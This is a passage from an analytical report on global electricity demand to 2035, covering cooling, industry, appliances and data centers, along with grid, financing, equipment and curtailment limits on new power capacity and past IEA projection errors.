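Worldwide, if the average air conditioner moves about three units of heat per unit of electricity, 2,900 TWh of electricity provides nearly 9,000 TWh of cooling. If heating supplies about the same amount of useful energy, mostly by burning fuel, it must use more than 9,000 TWh of final energy, over three times as much as cooling. Heating will therefore probably continue to use more energy than cooling in the usual statistics for a long time.

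Some news reports changed the claim. Income Magazine's *Planeta consumă mai multă energie pentru răcirea clădirilor decât pentru încălzirea lor*, a Romanian article that relays Bloomberg, describes *electricity* demand for cooling as overtaking that for heating. That would be much less remarkable, because most of the world's heating doesn't run on electricity. The article also attributes more than 40% of the growth in energy demand to cooling, without specifying that the figure refers to useful energy.

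The 40% can't be a share of the growth in electricity demand either, because cooling caused 14% of that growth between 2015 and 2025. Its share of useful energy is much higher because each unit of electricity provides several units of cooling.

The IEA projects that cooling will use 1,700 TWh more electricity in 2035 than today under stated policies, up from its estimate of 1,600 TWh earlier in the year. The agency also modeled a case with a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, in 2026–27 and similarly extreme weather every three years after that. This adds another 700 TWh, making the increase 40% larger, EconoTimes reported. More than 60% of the extra demand comes from people buying air conditioners sooner, and the rest from people running them longer. A family that buys an air conditioner because of a heat wave will use it for years.

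### Why cooling strains the grid

Cooling uses about 10% of the world's electricity over a year but accounts for 30% of peak demand, because people need it in the same season and at the same hours. In 2025, it contributed 1,400 GW to peaks around the world, a total across separate markets whose peaks don't all occur on the same day. Spread evenly over the year, the 2,900 TWh used for cooling would require only about 330 GW. Cooling demand at the peak is thus more than four times its average, compared with only about 1.1 times for all other uses.

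The IEA's World Energy Outlook 2025 projected that peak demand would rise by around 40% by 2035 under stated policies, with cooling as a major cause. If cooling's 1,400 GW is 30% of the total, peaks now add up to about 4,700 GW, and a 40% rise would be about 1,900 GW. The same edition attributed 500 GW to air conditioning, which is only about a quarter of that increase.

The 500 GW figure may be too low. If peak demand for cooling rose in proportion to its yearly use, the 1,700 TWh in the new Outlook would add about 820 GW. Much of the growth will be in tropical countries where people run air conditioners for most of the year, so the peak should rise more slowly than the yearly total. The heat-wave case would raise the peak again, by perhaps 300 GW.

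Hot weather also reduces supply just when demand is highest. Gas turbines and solar panels produce less power in the heat, and power lines can carry less. Electric cars could raise demand further at these times, since many drivers plug in when they get home, as their neighbors turn on the air conditioning.

### Efficient units, solar power and batteries

Better air conditioners could have the largest effect because they reduce demand at every hour. If units last about 12 years, roughly three-quarters of those in use in 2035 will have been bought in 2027 or later. If all of these were twice as efficient as the IEA assumes, cooling would use about 1,750 TWh less in 2035, which would cancel the projected increase. The peak would fall by a similar proportion.

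Governments are unlikely to get that far. At the pace of the past decade, new units would become only 20% more efficient by the mid-2030s, and the IEA's projection already includes some improvement. People may also run an efficient air conditioner longer because it costs less to run. But standards that fall short of the technical limit would still be worthwhile. In the Indian example, an improvement of 50% instead of 100% would cut 54 GW of peak demand to 36 GW.

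Changes in behavior and buildings can help sooner. An air conditioner set at 26°C with a fan running keeps people as comfortable as one set at 24°C without a fan, and uses around 25% less energy. Since March 2026, six Asian countries have set minimum temperatures of 24°C to 26°C in offices to save fuel during the Hormuz crisis. Insulation and shade reduce the heat that enters a building, but stricter building codes work slowly because most existing homes will still be standing in 2035.

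Solar panels suit cooling better than most other uses of electricity, since hot days are often sunny. They can meet most of the extra demand in the early afternoon. But demand stays high after sunset, because walls and streets release stored heat and people return to warm homes. Each additional solar farm therefore does less to meet peak demand, which is why solar's capacity credit falls as more is built.

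Batteries can cover much of the evening demand. Supplying 54 GW for four hours would take 216 GWh of batteries, nearly as much as the world installed in 2025. With air conditioners that are twice as efficient, India would need only 108 GWh. The batteries could recharge each morning and would be useful almost every day for months.

Four hours of battery storage may not be enough in India, where many families run the bedroom air conditioner all night. During humid monsoon weeks, clouds can also cut solar output while the nights stay hot. Some cooling can be moved to times when electricity is plentiful. A well-insulated building can be cooled in the afternoon and stay comfortable into the evening, and district cooling systems, such as those in Dubai and Singapore, can chill water then and use it later. To meet the rest of the demand, India would still need hydropower, coal or gas plants, or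 batteries that can last through the night.

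## Industry and appliances, and how the causes of growth compare

Air conditioning, electric vehicles and data centers, the three causes Birol named, account for only about a third of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA projects to 2035 under stated policies (about 3,650 of 10,300 TWh). Factories probably add at least as much as those three combined, and most of the rest comes from ordinary equipment in homes, shops and offices.

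In Power Magazine's account of the 2025 Outlook, Birol traced the growth back to household appliances, industrial processes and air conditioning, and said that artificial intelligence, air conditioners and electric cars were now driving it further. But he named only the usual three causes in an interview that The New York Times published on November 27, 2026 (Friedman, *Climate Talks Imploded, but the ‘Age of Electricity’ Rolls On*).

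### Total demand

World electricity demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, a year of intense heat waves, and by 3% in 2025, when the weather was milder and manufacturing weaker in some regions. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), part of a mid-year update, forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

The agency's longer forecast, from February 2026, also has electricity demand growing by an average of 3.6% a year through 2030, compared with 2.8% over the past decade. Demand would rise by about 1,100 TWh a year instead of 700 TWh. In the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, Keisuke Sadamori, the agency's director of energy markets and security, compared the five-year increase to adding the demand of more than two European Unions.

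Electricity demand has usually grown at about the same rate as the world economy. In 2024 it grew faster, for the first time in three decades outside a crisis. The two grew at almost the same rate in 2025, and the IEA expects electricity demand to grow faster than the economy again through 2030.

Emerging economies, including China, account for nearly 80% of the expected increase. Their share was about 95% over the past decade, when demand in rich countries barely grew.

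### Birol's lower figure for 2026

Birol told Friedman that electricity demand rose by about 3% in 2026, while total energy demand stayed flat. He attributed the flat total largely to disrupted oil supplies and higher fuel prices after the war in Iran. The article doesn't explain why electricity demand grew more slowly than the 3.6% the IEA had forecast mid-year.

The gap of 0.6 percentage points is about 170 TWh. Some of it may be rounding, since growth of 3.4% would also round to "about 3%". Expensive fuel probably explains a little more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) names Pakistan and Bangladesh as countries where high fuel costs and supply disruptions were holding down consumption. But those two countries together use around 250 TWh a year, so even a 10% cut would account for only 25 TWh.

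If the gap is real, the slowdown must have reached bigger countries. The mid-year forecast had demand growing by 5.5% in China and 7% in India. If it had grown by 4.5% and 4% instead, the world would have used about 145 TWh less. No published figures yet show whether that happened. The IEA warned in the mid-year update that the fighting could weaken the world economy and reduce electricity demand, and it later published a release titled *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency* (2026).

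One weak year would make little difference to the 12,000 GW. After growth of 3% in 2026, demand would have to grow by about 3.75% a year to reach the same level in 2030.

Birol's claim that electricity demand is growing three times as fast as total energy demand can't apply to 2026, because total demand didn't grow. In 2025, electricity demand grew about 2.3 times as fast, according to the IEA.

### The causes in terawatt-hours

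The table breaks down the growth forecast in the IEA's February report, *Electricity 2026* (2026), in which consumption rises from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030.

| Cause | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, agriculture and other | about 2,150 | 40% |
| Appliances, lighting and other equipment in buildings | about 1,400 | 26% |
| Cooling and heat pumps | about 800 | 15% |
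| Transport, mostly electric vehicles | about 600 | 11% |
| Data centers | about 460 | 9% |
| **Total** | **about 5,400** | **100%** |

The IEA published most of these figures as shares, so the terawatt-hours are approximate. Buildings account for 49% of the increase, or about 2,650 TWh. Cooling, heat pumps and data centers make up "almost half" of that, taken here as 1,260 TWh. PV Tech reported 460 TWh for data centers, which leaves 800 TWh for cooling and heat pumps. Transport's share is "more than 10%", taken here as 11%. The industry row is the remainder, which probably includes a small amount for agriculture.

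The increase for data centers has gone up since February, to 515 TWh in the 2026 Outlook. The IEA has also raised its estimate of total consumption in 2025 to 28,600 TWh, and growth of 3.6% a year from there adds about 5,530 TWh by 2030. The share hardly changes:

515 ÷ 5,530 ≈ 9%

The pattern was similar in 2025, when world electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh. Electric vehicles used 38% more electricity than in 2024, but electric vehicles and data centers each added only about 70 TWh, together less than a fifth of the increase. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings other than data centers provided most of the growth.

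Birol's three causes better explain why demand is growing faster than before. Over the past decade, transport added about 28 TWh a year and cooling about 98 TWh. Data centers added about 41 TWh a year over the past five years. In the table, the three together add roughly 350 TWh a year, excluding a small allowance for heat pumps. That is about 180 TWh a year more than before, or a little under half of the rise in annual demand growth from 700 TWh to 1,100 TWh. The rest of the acceleration comes mainly from industry and appliances.

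### What industrial growth consists of

The IEA expects industrial electricity demand to grow faster than in the past decade, particularly in light industries such as machinery, electronics, food and textiles. Heavy industries like metals, chemicals and cement use far more energy per tonne of product, but much of that energy comes from burning fuel.

Aluminum is a major exception. Smelters make it by passing a current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten salt, which takes about 14,000 kWh per tonne. The world makes a little over 70 million tonnes a year, so smelting uses about 1,000 TWh, twice as much as all data centers. This use may not grow quickly, because China makes more than half of the world's aluminum and its government limits smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year, a level the industry has nearly reached.

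Steelmaking could add more electricity demand. A traditional steelworks burns coal to turn iron ore into iron, while an electric arc furnace melts scrap using about 500 kWh of electricity per tonne. If steelmakers moved 100 million tonnes of production to arc furnaces, they would use about 50 TWh more electricity and much less coal. Chemical companies use electricity to split salt water into chlorine and caustic soda, and to run pumps and compressors.

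The factories that make solar panels and batteries use a lot of electricity. Manufacturers need about 2,000 tonnes of highly purified silicon for each gigawatt of panels, and purifying a kilogram takes about 55 kWh. For 600 GW of panels, that comes to 66 TWh, not counting the electricity used to slice the silicon and make the cells. At the 13% capacity factor used earlier, the panels would generate that much in about five weeks.

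Making battery cells takes very roughly 40 kWh of energy per kWh of storage, much of it for drying the materials and the factory air. A 60 kWh car battery therefore takes about 2,400 kWh, nearly as much as a typical electric car uses in a year. So making batteries raises a country's industrial demand even when it exports the cars.

Electric heat also adds to the growth in electricity demand. Food, paper and textile factories need steam and hot water, mostly below 200°C, and usually burn gas or coal to produce them. A dairy that needs 10 GWh of heat a year might burn 11 GWh of gas in a boiler. An industrial heat pump that moves 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity would use 4 GWh. The switch would lower the dairy's energy bill only if electricity cost less than about 2.8 times as much as gas per kilowatt-hour, and the dairy would also have to pay for the heat pump. Expensive gas during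 the Hormuz crisis makes the switch more attractive, except where gas-fired power plants also push up the price of electricity.

### Appliances

The second row of the table includes refrigerators, washing machines, televisions, cooking, water heating and lighting, as well as equipment in shops, offices and hospitals. No single device accounts for much of it.

If homes make up half of the 1,400 TWh, the increase is about 300 kWh for each of the world's 2.3 billion or so households, roughly what a refrigerator uses in a year. Growth on that scale needs no new technology, because as incomes rise, families who have only lights, a fan and a television buy a refrigerator and later a washing machine. Efficiency slows the growth, since a new refrigerator uses much less electricity than an old one of the same size, but a family's first refrigerator still adds to demand.

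### China, India, Europe and the United States

| Region | Growth a year | Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Largest causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | about 2,600 | Industry, about half if recent trends continue |
| India | 6.4% | over 570 | Industry, about a third; cooling, over a fifth |
| United States | close to 2% | over 420 | Data centers, about half |
| European Union | 2.3% | about 300 | Buildings, about half; transport, over a third |

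These figures come from the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, and Europe's shares are approximate. Southeast Asia and the rest of the world add the remaining 1,500 TWh. Demand in Southeast Asia is growing by 5.3% a year.

China's electricity demand is growing more slowly in percentage terms than its average of 6.5% a year over the past decade. But it is growing from a much higher level, so the yearly increase rises from 450 TWh to 520 TWh. Industry accounted for half of the growth over the past five years. If that share holds, Chinese factories will add about 1,300 TWh of demand by 2030, more than twice as much as all the world's data centers will add.

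Chinese industry is therefore a bigger uncertainty in the forecast than AI. Its electricity demand grew by 6.0% in 2023, 5.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, which attributes the slowdown to trade barriers, global economic uncertainty and weak consumption at home. Industry uses roughly 60% of China's electricity, so growth of 3.7% a year would still add about 1,100 TWh by 2030, while growth of 2% a year would add about 600 TWh. The difference between 600 TWh and 1,300 TWh is larger than the expected growth in electricity demand from data centers worldwide.

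In the United States, data centers account for roughly 210 TWh of the 420 TWh increase, close to the 202 TWh they add in Spencer and Singh's Base Case. The IEA had already raised its US forecast in *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, largely because of data centers. New semiconductor and battery factories, air conditioners, heat pumps and electric cars account for much of the other half.

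The United States accounts for only about 8% of the world's growth in electricity demand but at least 40% of the growth from data centers. In the rest of the world, data centers cause 5% or 6% of the growth in electricity demand. An American power company can reasonably treat AI as the main reason to build new plants, but a company in India or Indonesia usually can't.

European demand is recovering from a slump. Industrial consumption fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, during the last energy crisis, and had hardly recovered by 2025. The IEA doesn't expect total EU demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028. Factories add only about 50 TWh by 2030, assuming a moderate recovery. Transport adds more than 100 TWh, so electric vehicles matter more to demand growth in Europe than in most other regions.

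In India, cooling adds well over 100 TWh to electricity demand by 2030, and industry adds about 190 TWh. Growth varies with the weather. Demand grew by only 1.4% in 2025, after four years of growth above 6%, partly because an early monsoon reduced the need to pump water onto fields.

Of Birol's three causes, air conditioning contributes most to the forecast, mainly in India, Southeast Asia and other hot countries where incomes are rising. Electric vehicles and data centers add similar amounts until 2030, but vehicles add more by 2035 in the IEA's main projections. At the average capacity factor of 18% estimated earlier, the three together would need about 2,300 GW of new capacity by 2035, or about a fifth of the 12,000 GW. Industry, appliances and other uses would need about 4,200 GW. Most of the rest would cover losses and displace older plants.

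## What could keep the plants from being built or used

Factories can make enough solar panels and batteries for the 12,000 GW, and investors have the money for most of the plants. But large solar and wind farms often wait years for a grid connection, and gas plants wait years for turbines. In many poorer countries, high financing costs can stop a project before it gets that far. Plants that do open may still earn less than their owners hoped, because more and more solar power arrives when the grid already has plenty.

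A 100 MW solar farm would cost about $70 million, based on the IEA's average solar cost of $0.7 billion per gigawatt in 2025. At a capacity factor of 15%, it would generate about 131 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Its developer would need permits, financing, equipment and a grid connection, and would then have to sell the electricity. These steps overlap, but failure at any one of them can end the project.

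### Permits

There is no good worldwide count of plants waiting for permits, so the evidence comes from individual countries. Germany is one of the more encouraging cases. In 2022 its parliament declared renewable energy in the overriding public interest, which makes it harder for opponents to block a wind farm. German authorities approved about 14 GW of onshore wind turbines in 2024, nearly twice as much as in 2023. Developers installed only about 3 GW in 2024, because a wind farm usually takes two years or more to complete after approval.

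Offshore wind farms in the United States depend on federal permits. According to the IEA, companies committed more than $5 billion to new ones in 2024 but have since stopped making new commitments. Congress is also phasing out tax credits for wind and solar farms that start construction after July 4, 2026. The IEA expects fairly strong construction this year and next, but is less sure about later years.

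Nuclear developers need approval for the reactor design as well as the site. Technology companies have announced plans involving more than 50 GW of new reactors in the United States. But as of May, only one American company had won approval for a small modular reactor, a type that would be built in sections, mostly in factories.

Permits delay power lines even more than power plants, because a line crosses many people's land. In 2023 the IEA estimated that a new line takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for a renewable power plant. In 2006 developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, but they didn't start building it until 2023.

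### Money and the cost of capital

The world will invest about $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), a summary of its World Energy Investment report. About $2.2 trillion will go to grids, storage, renewables, nuclear power, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification, and the other $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. Companies had effectively committed about three-quarters of the total before the war in Iran began, so most of the war's effect on investment will come later.

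Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the total:

| Investment in electricity supply, 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 |
| Grids | about 550 |
| Gas-fired plants | nearly 120 |
| Batteries | more than 100 |
| Nuclear power | more than 80 |
| **Total, including coal plants and other spending** | **about 1,600** |

Solar power's share is $365 billion a year, which would pay for about 520 GW at $0.7 billion per gigawatt. Building 650 GW a year, the pace assumed earlier for the 12,000 GW, would cost about $455 billion, or about a quarter more. The increase would be smaller if panels and batteries kept getting cheaper, as they did in 2025, when renewable investment fell while construction rose.

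Money doesn't seem scarce worldwide. In 2025, private funds that specialize in clean energy held $92 billion that they had raised but not yet invested. The IEA takes this as a sign that investor interest has outpaced the supply of deals. Banks increased their project lending for low-emissions power by 51% that year.

The price of money is a bigger problem, and it varies enormously by country. A project's **cost of capital** is the average yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require. For a farm that costs C and repays its investors in equal installments over 25 years at a rate r:

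yearly repayment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−25)

The table applies this to the $70 million solar farm, with assumed running costs of $1.3 million a year.

| | 5% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly repayment | $5.0 million | $7.7 million |
| Running costs | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $48 | $69 |
| Share of cost due to financing | 35% | 55% |

The panels, the sunshine and the workers' wages are the same in both columns, but the electricity costs over 40% more in the second. Real projects show a similar pattern. The IEA reports that the cost of capital is at least twice as high in emerging and developing economies outside China as in rich countries. It makes up at least half the cost of solar power in those economies, compared with about a third in rich countries and China.

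Investors ask for higher returns because they face more risk. Inflation may be high, and the state power company that buys the electricity may be close to bankruptcy. Exchange rates are a particular danger when a plant borrows in dollars but sells its power in local currency. If that currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the plant's income in dollars falls by a fifth while its loan payments stay the same. Investors may also struggle to sell their stake later, which makes it harder to move the money into another project.

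High financing costs hurt solar, wind and nuclear power most, because owners pay nearly all the costs at the start. The owner of a gas plant spends much of the money later, on fuel. High financing costs can therefore push a poor country toward plants that cost more over their lifetimes.

Investment in emerging and developing economies other than China matters a great deal for Birol's forecast. These economies have two-thirds of the world's people but receive only 20% of the investment in electricity. They accounted for a tenth of the growth in energy investment over the past decade, and in the IEA's exploratory scenarios they account for more than half over the next. The war has made that increase harder to achieve by raising long-term borrowing costs.

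Governments and development banks can reduce the risk with guarantees, long-term purchase contracts and cheap loans. In the example, cutting the cost of capital from 10% to 9% would lower the cost of electricity from $69 to $64 per megawatt-hour. Across all these countries, a cut of one percentage point would save an average of $30 billion a year by 2035 under stated policies. But foreign public lenders and donors committed only about $58 billion to energy there in 2024, nearly 40% of it from Chinese institutions.

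### Transformers and gas turbines

The solar farm's developer can buy panels quickly, though probably from a Chinese supply chain. China has 95% of the world's capacity to make the silicon wafers inside them, so a trade dispute could make panels harder to get. The farm also needs a transformer to raise its electricity to the grid's voltage, and waits for transformers now exceed 160 weeks, or about three years, according to Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026).

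The transformer shortage hurts grid companies more than solar developers, because grid companies need transformers for every new substation and to replace old transformers. Solar developers can often order one while they wait for a grid connection. The IEA reported in early 2025 that transformer prices had risen by about 75% since 2019 and that cable prices had nearly doubled.

Production of large transformers is hard to speed up. Manufacturers design many of them for a single site, and skilled workers wind the copper around a core of special steel that few mills produce. Equipment makers are expanding, but not quickly. Their capital spending in the first nine months of 2025 was 12% higher than a year earlier. Many grid companies now reserve several years of supply.

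Gas turbines are scarcer still. Companies committed to 130 GW of new gas plants in 2025, the most in 25 years. According to Wood Mackenzie, turbine orders stood at 110 GW at the end of that year, but manufacturers can make only 60 to 70 GW a year. It expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times as much as in 2019. At that price, 500 MW of turbines would cost about $300 million, some $200 million more than in 2019.

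Those figures somewhat understate how much gas power factories can supply. An efficient gas plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, which provides about a third of the plant's power. Factories that make 65 GW of gas turbines a year could therefore equip nearly 100 GW of such plants.

Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine differ. Rystad Energy says order books are full for three years, Wood Mackenzie puts the wait at six, and Mitsubishi Power's regional head said five in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Turbine size probably explains part of the difference. Only a few companies can cast the heat-resistant blades, each a single crystal of metal, and few forges can make the largest parts. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and Utility Dive reports that 70% of the units ordered last year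 were under 100 MW.

Gas turbine manufacturers are adding production capacity. GE Vernova plans to raise its output from 20 GW to 30 GW a year by 2030, although an analyst told Utility Dive that this would depend on firm orders. Siemens Energy now expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, up from its earlier forecast of 90 to 100 GW, according to S&P Global. That forecast may be optimistic, since it requires several manufacturers to expand at once. They have reason to be careful, because they expanded for an American gas boom around 2000 and orders collapsed a few years later.

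The wait for turbines is around five years, so the owner of a large gas plant would have to order them by about 2029 to have the plant running by the end of 2035. Countries that can't get turbines early enough may have to choose another source of power. The IEA says orders from the United States and the Middle East are limiting supply elsewhere. In Vietnam, where imported gas has also become risky, a developer has asked to replace a planned 4.3 GW gas plant with solar, wind and batteries.

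### The wait for a grid connection

According to the IEA, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large customers such as data centers. Almost 600 GW of that was renewable capacity in late-stage development in 2025, about as much as the world builds in nine months. Rystad Energy puts the wait at five to seven years in key markets.

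The farm's developer joins a queue by asking the grid company to study how another 100 MW would affect nearby lines and substations. The company may find that one line would overload on sunny days and that a new one would cost $30 million. The developer often has to pay part of that. If this makes the farm unprofitable and the developer withdraws, the company may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

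Developers very often withdraw their requests to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US developers had completed only 13% of the capacity for which they requested connections between 2000 and 2019. The laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage in US queues at the end of 2024, almost as much as the IEA's figure for queues worldwide. The IEA probably leaves out many early applications, which makes its total smaller but more meaningful.

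A shorter queue for grid connections wouldn't get all of these plants built. In 2025 the grid operator PJM said that about 46 GW of projects had completed its connection process but remained unbuilt because of problems with permits, financing or equipment.

Queues have grown largely because companies have built power plants faster than lines. Yearly spending on generation has risen by almost 70% since 2015, to $1 trillion, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. Spending on grids has grown at less than half that pace, to $400 billion. That is about 40 cents for each dollar spent on power plants, down from at least 50 cents in 2015.

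Grid spending is now catching up. It reached nearly $450 billion in 2025 and should reach about $550 billion this year, close to the roughly $600 billion the IEA thinks the world will need in 2030. But some of the increase only covers higher prices. If equipment prices rose by 10% in a year, a 17% increase in spending would buy only about 6% more equipment. The IEA can't say how much of the recent increase is inflation, and it still considers the spending too low.

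China's State Grid Corporation has approved $100 billion in spending for this year and has brought forward projects planned for 2027 and 2028. India plans to spend $91 billion on long-distance lines by 2036. Lines take so long to complete that much of what grid companies approve after 2030 will come too late for plants that have to open by 2035.

### Curtailment and negative prices

A connected solar farm may still lose some of its output to curtailment. Grid operators report curtailment in different ways, and full figures for 2026 aren't available yet, so the rates below are only roughly comparable.

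| Place | Period | Wind and solar output curtailed |
|---|---|---|
| China | First half of 2025 | about 6% to 7%, up from 3% to 4% in 2024 |
| Brazil | 2025 | about 20% |
| Great Britain (wind only) | 2024 | about 8 TWh, or roughly 9% |
| Germany (all renewables) | 2024 | about 9 TWh, or 3.5% |
| California | 2024 | 3.4 TWh, or roughly 5% |

Some regions lose much more than the national average. Solar farms in Tibet lost about 30% of their potential output in 2024. Most of Britain's losses are in Scotland, where wind farms can produce more than the lines to England can carry. Brazil has the same problem between its windy northeast and the cities of the southeast.

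The earlier estimate of what the 12,000 GW could generate assumed that 5% of the new wind and solar output, or 550 TWh a year, would go unused. At Brazil's rate, the loss would be 2,200 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all the world's electric vehicles to use in 2035.

When a market has too much power, the price can fall below zero, but some plants keep running. A coal plant may find it cheaper to pay buyers for a few hours than to shut down and restart, and a wind farm with a subsidy for each megawatt-hour can make money at a slightly negative price. Most households with rooftop panels don't buy or sell power at the market price. The IEA describes negative prices as a sign of too little flexibility, which can have technical, regulatory or contractual causes.

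| Market | Hours with negative prices, first half of 2026 | Comparison with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California | about 20% | similar |
| South Australia | about 20% | similar |
| Spain | 17% | up from 10% |
| Sweden and Finland | about 2% | down from about 6% |

According to the IEA, Germany had negative electricity prices in 573 hours of 2025, or 6.5% of the year, up from 457 hours in 2024.

Negative prices in 20% of all hours could affect almost half of a solar farm's productive hours. Half a year has about 4,340 hours, so prices were negative for about 870 of them. If solar farms produce strongly for ten hours a day, they have about 1,810 productive hours in that time, and the negative prices could all have occurred in those hours.

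Even a small loss of output can greatly reduce investors' returns. If the 100 MW farm sells all its output at $55 per megawatt-hour, it earns $7.2 million a year, or $5.9 million after running costs. Over 25 years, that is an annual return of about 6.9% on the $70 million investment. If the grid operator curtails a tenth of the output without compensation, the return falls to about 5.5%. If the average price of the remaining output also falls by a tenth, the return is about 4%, below a 5% cost of capital.

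Fixed-price contracts protect an owner from falling prices by shifting the loss to someone else, usually the government or electricity customers. China ended that protection for new wind and solar farms in June 2025. The IEA reports that China's wind and solar additions in the second half of the year were 28% lower than a year earlier, and that its solar installations were down 31% in the first quarter of 2026. Part of the drop followed from the rush to build before the deadline, but uncertainty about prices also slowed Chinese companies, even though they had plenty of panels and factories.

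### What the remedies have achieved

Batteries have the best record so far. They can move solar power to the evening and store electricity behind a full power line until the line has room. But competition is reducing their income. Battery owners in Texas used to earn much of their money by helping to keep the grid stable from second to second, which takes only a limited number of batteries. As more opened, total battery revenue there fell by 50% in 2025. Developers still expected to add nearly 14 GW in 2026. The IEA sees the competition as a growing threat to developers' ability to borrow.

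California has installed many batteries too, and its hours of negative prices have stopped increasing but haven't become rare. Sweden and Finland have done better, which the IEA attributes to more flexible supply and demand. Finnish heating companies, for example, have installed large electric boilers that heat water for whole districts when electricity is cheap.

Data centers could also reduce the need for new plants by adjusting their demand. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that existing US power plants could supply 76 GW of new, steady demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use. They would have to cut back during about 85 hours a year on average. The study didn't test whether there are enough lines to each site, so the real potential is smaller.

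A data center that costs $45,000 per kilowatt and lasts five years loses about $9,000 of value per kilowatt each year. If cutting its power use for a few hours a year gives up 0.25% of that value, the loss is about $23 per kilowatt. Keeping a gas plant ready for those hours might cost $100 per kilowatt a year, so cutting use makes sense if the work can wait.

Data centers can delay some of their computing to reduce their power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing less urgent jobs. The trial was tiny compared with a campus of 360,000 GPUs, and a company that sells instant answers has less freedom to slow its work than one that is training a model. In Texas, a 2025 law on large customers lets the grid operator order new data centers to cut their power use in an emergency.

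Several grid operators have changed their connection queues to favor projects that are ready to build over those that applied first. Britain's queue had grown to more than 700 GW, several times what the country could use. In December 2025 its system operator gave priority to about 280 GW and moved or removed most of the rest. Developers of the chosen projects now have more believable connection dates, but the reform didn't add new lines, and it is too early to know how many of those projects will open on time.

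Grid companies can also let a plant connect before they finish reinforcing the network if it agrees to reduce its output when the lines are full. The IEA estimates that these "non-firm" connections could make room for 750 to 900 GW of waiting projects. Those projects would start earlier but lose some output to curtailment, which may be worthwhile for a solar farm with its own battery.

Better use of existing lines could make room for another 450 to 700 GW. A power line heats up as it carries more current, and operators usually set its limit for a hot, still day. With dynamic line rating, sensors measure the actual conditions, and the operator can send more power when cold air or wind cools the line. PPL, a Pennsylvania power company, fitted sensors to several congested lines and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year, using equipment that cost far less than new lines. Congestion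 also changes with weather and fuel prices, so the sensors may not account for all of the savings. Companies can also replace the wires on existing towers with modern ones that carry up to twice as much power.

The IEA's estimates add up to 1,200 to 1,600 GW of projects, including batteries and large customers, or about half of the present queue. The measures could clear that much if governments changed the rules and companies installed the equipment promptly.

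### Which limit comes first

The table shows how long builders typically need and which obstacle usually stops them first. The building times don't include waits.

| Technology | Time to build | First limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | About 1 year | Grid connection; in China and other places with much solar, the midday price |
| Onshore wind | About 2 years | Permits, then grid connection |
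| Large batteries | About 1 year | Grid connection, then falling income as more open |
| Gas plants | 2 to 3 years | Turbines, with waits of 3 to 6 years |
| Nuclear plants | Often 10 years | Construction time; for new designs, approval |
| Coal plants outside China | About 4 years | Finance |

Small solar systems avoid most of these limits. A household or factory that uses its own solar power needs no new long-distance line, which helps explain why Pakistan could add so much so quickly. Small systems are limited first by whether buyers can afford the panels. Later, as in Pakistan, the grid company may lose so many daytime sales that it struggles to pay for the network everyone still needs at night.

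In poorer countries, the cost of capital often stops a project before anything in the table does. A solar farm there may have a permit, a buyer and a nearby power line with spare capacity, and still not be worth building at 10% interest.

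## How earlier IEA projections of power capacity turned out

In 2016, the IEA's main scenario implied that the world would add about 2,000 GW of generating capacity in the ten years to the end of 2025, after subtracting retirements. The world added about 4,400 GW, not counting batteries. Most of the difference was solar power, which the IEA underestimated in successive World Energy Outlooks. The IEA also overestimated nuclear power and the growth of electricity demand in rich countries.

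If Birol's forecast of 12,000 GW contains the same kind of error, the actual figure could be much higher. But solar power is now so large that it can't exceed the IEA's projections by the same factor again.

### The 2016 projection for 2025

The main scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2016* was the New Policies Scenario, a forerunner of today's Stated Policies Scenario. It included the pledges governments had made for the Paris climate agreement. The table gives each error as a percentage of the actual figure, so a minus sign means the projection was too low.

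| | Projected for 2025 | Actual, 2025 | Error | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 715 GW | about 2,800 GW | −2,085 GW | −74% |
| Wind | 903 GW | 1,291 GW | −388 GW | −30% |
| Hydropower, including pumped storage | 1,484 GW | 1,456 GW | +28 GW | +2% |
| Nuclear | 468 GW | 401 GW | +67 GW | +17% |
| Coal | 2,228 GW | about 2,200 GW | about +30 GW | +1% |
| Gas | 2,029 GW | about 1,950 GW | about +80 GW | +4% |
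| **Total capacity, without batteries** | **8,371 GW** | **about 10,800 GW** | **−2,430 GW** | **−22%** |
| **Electricity generated** | **29,540 TWh** | **about 31,700 TWh** | **−2,160 TWh** | **−7%** |

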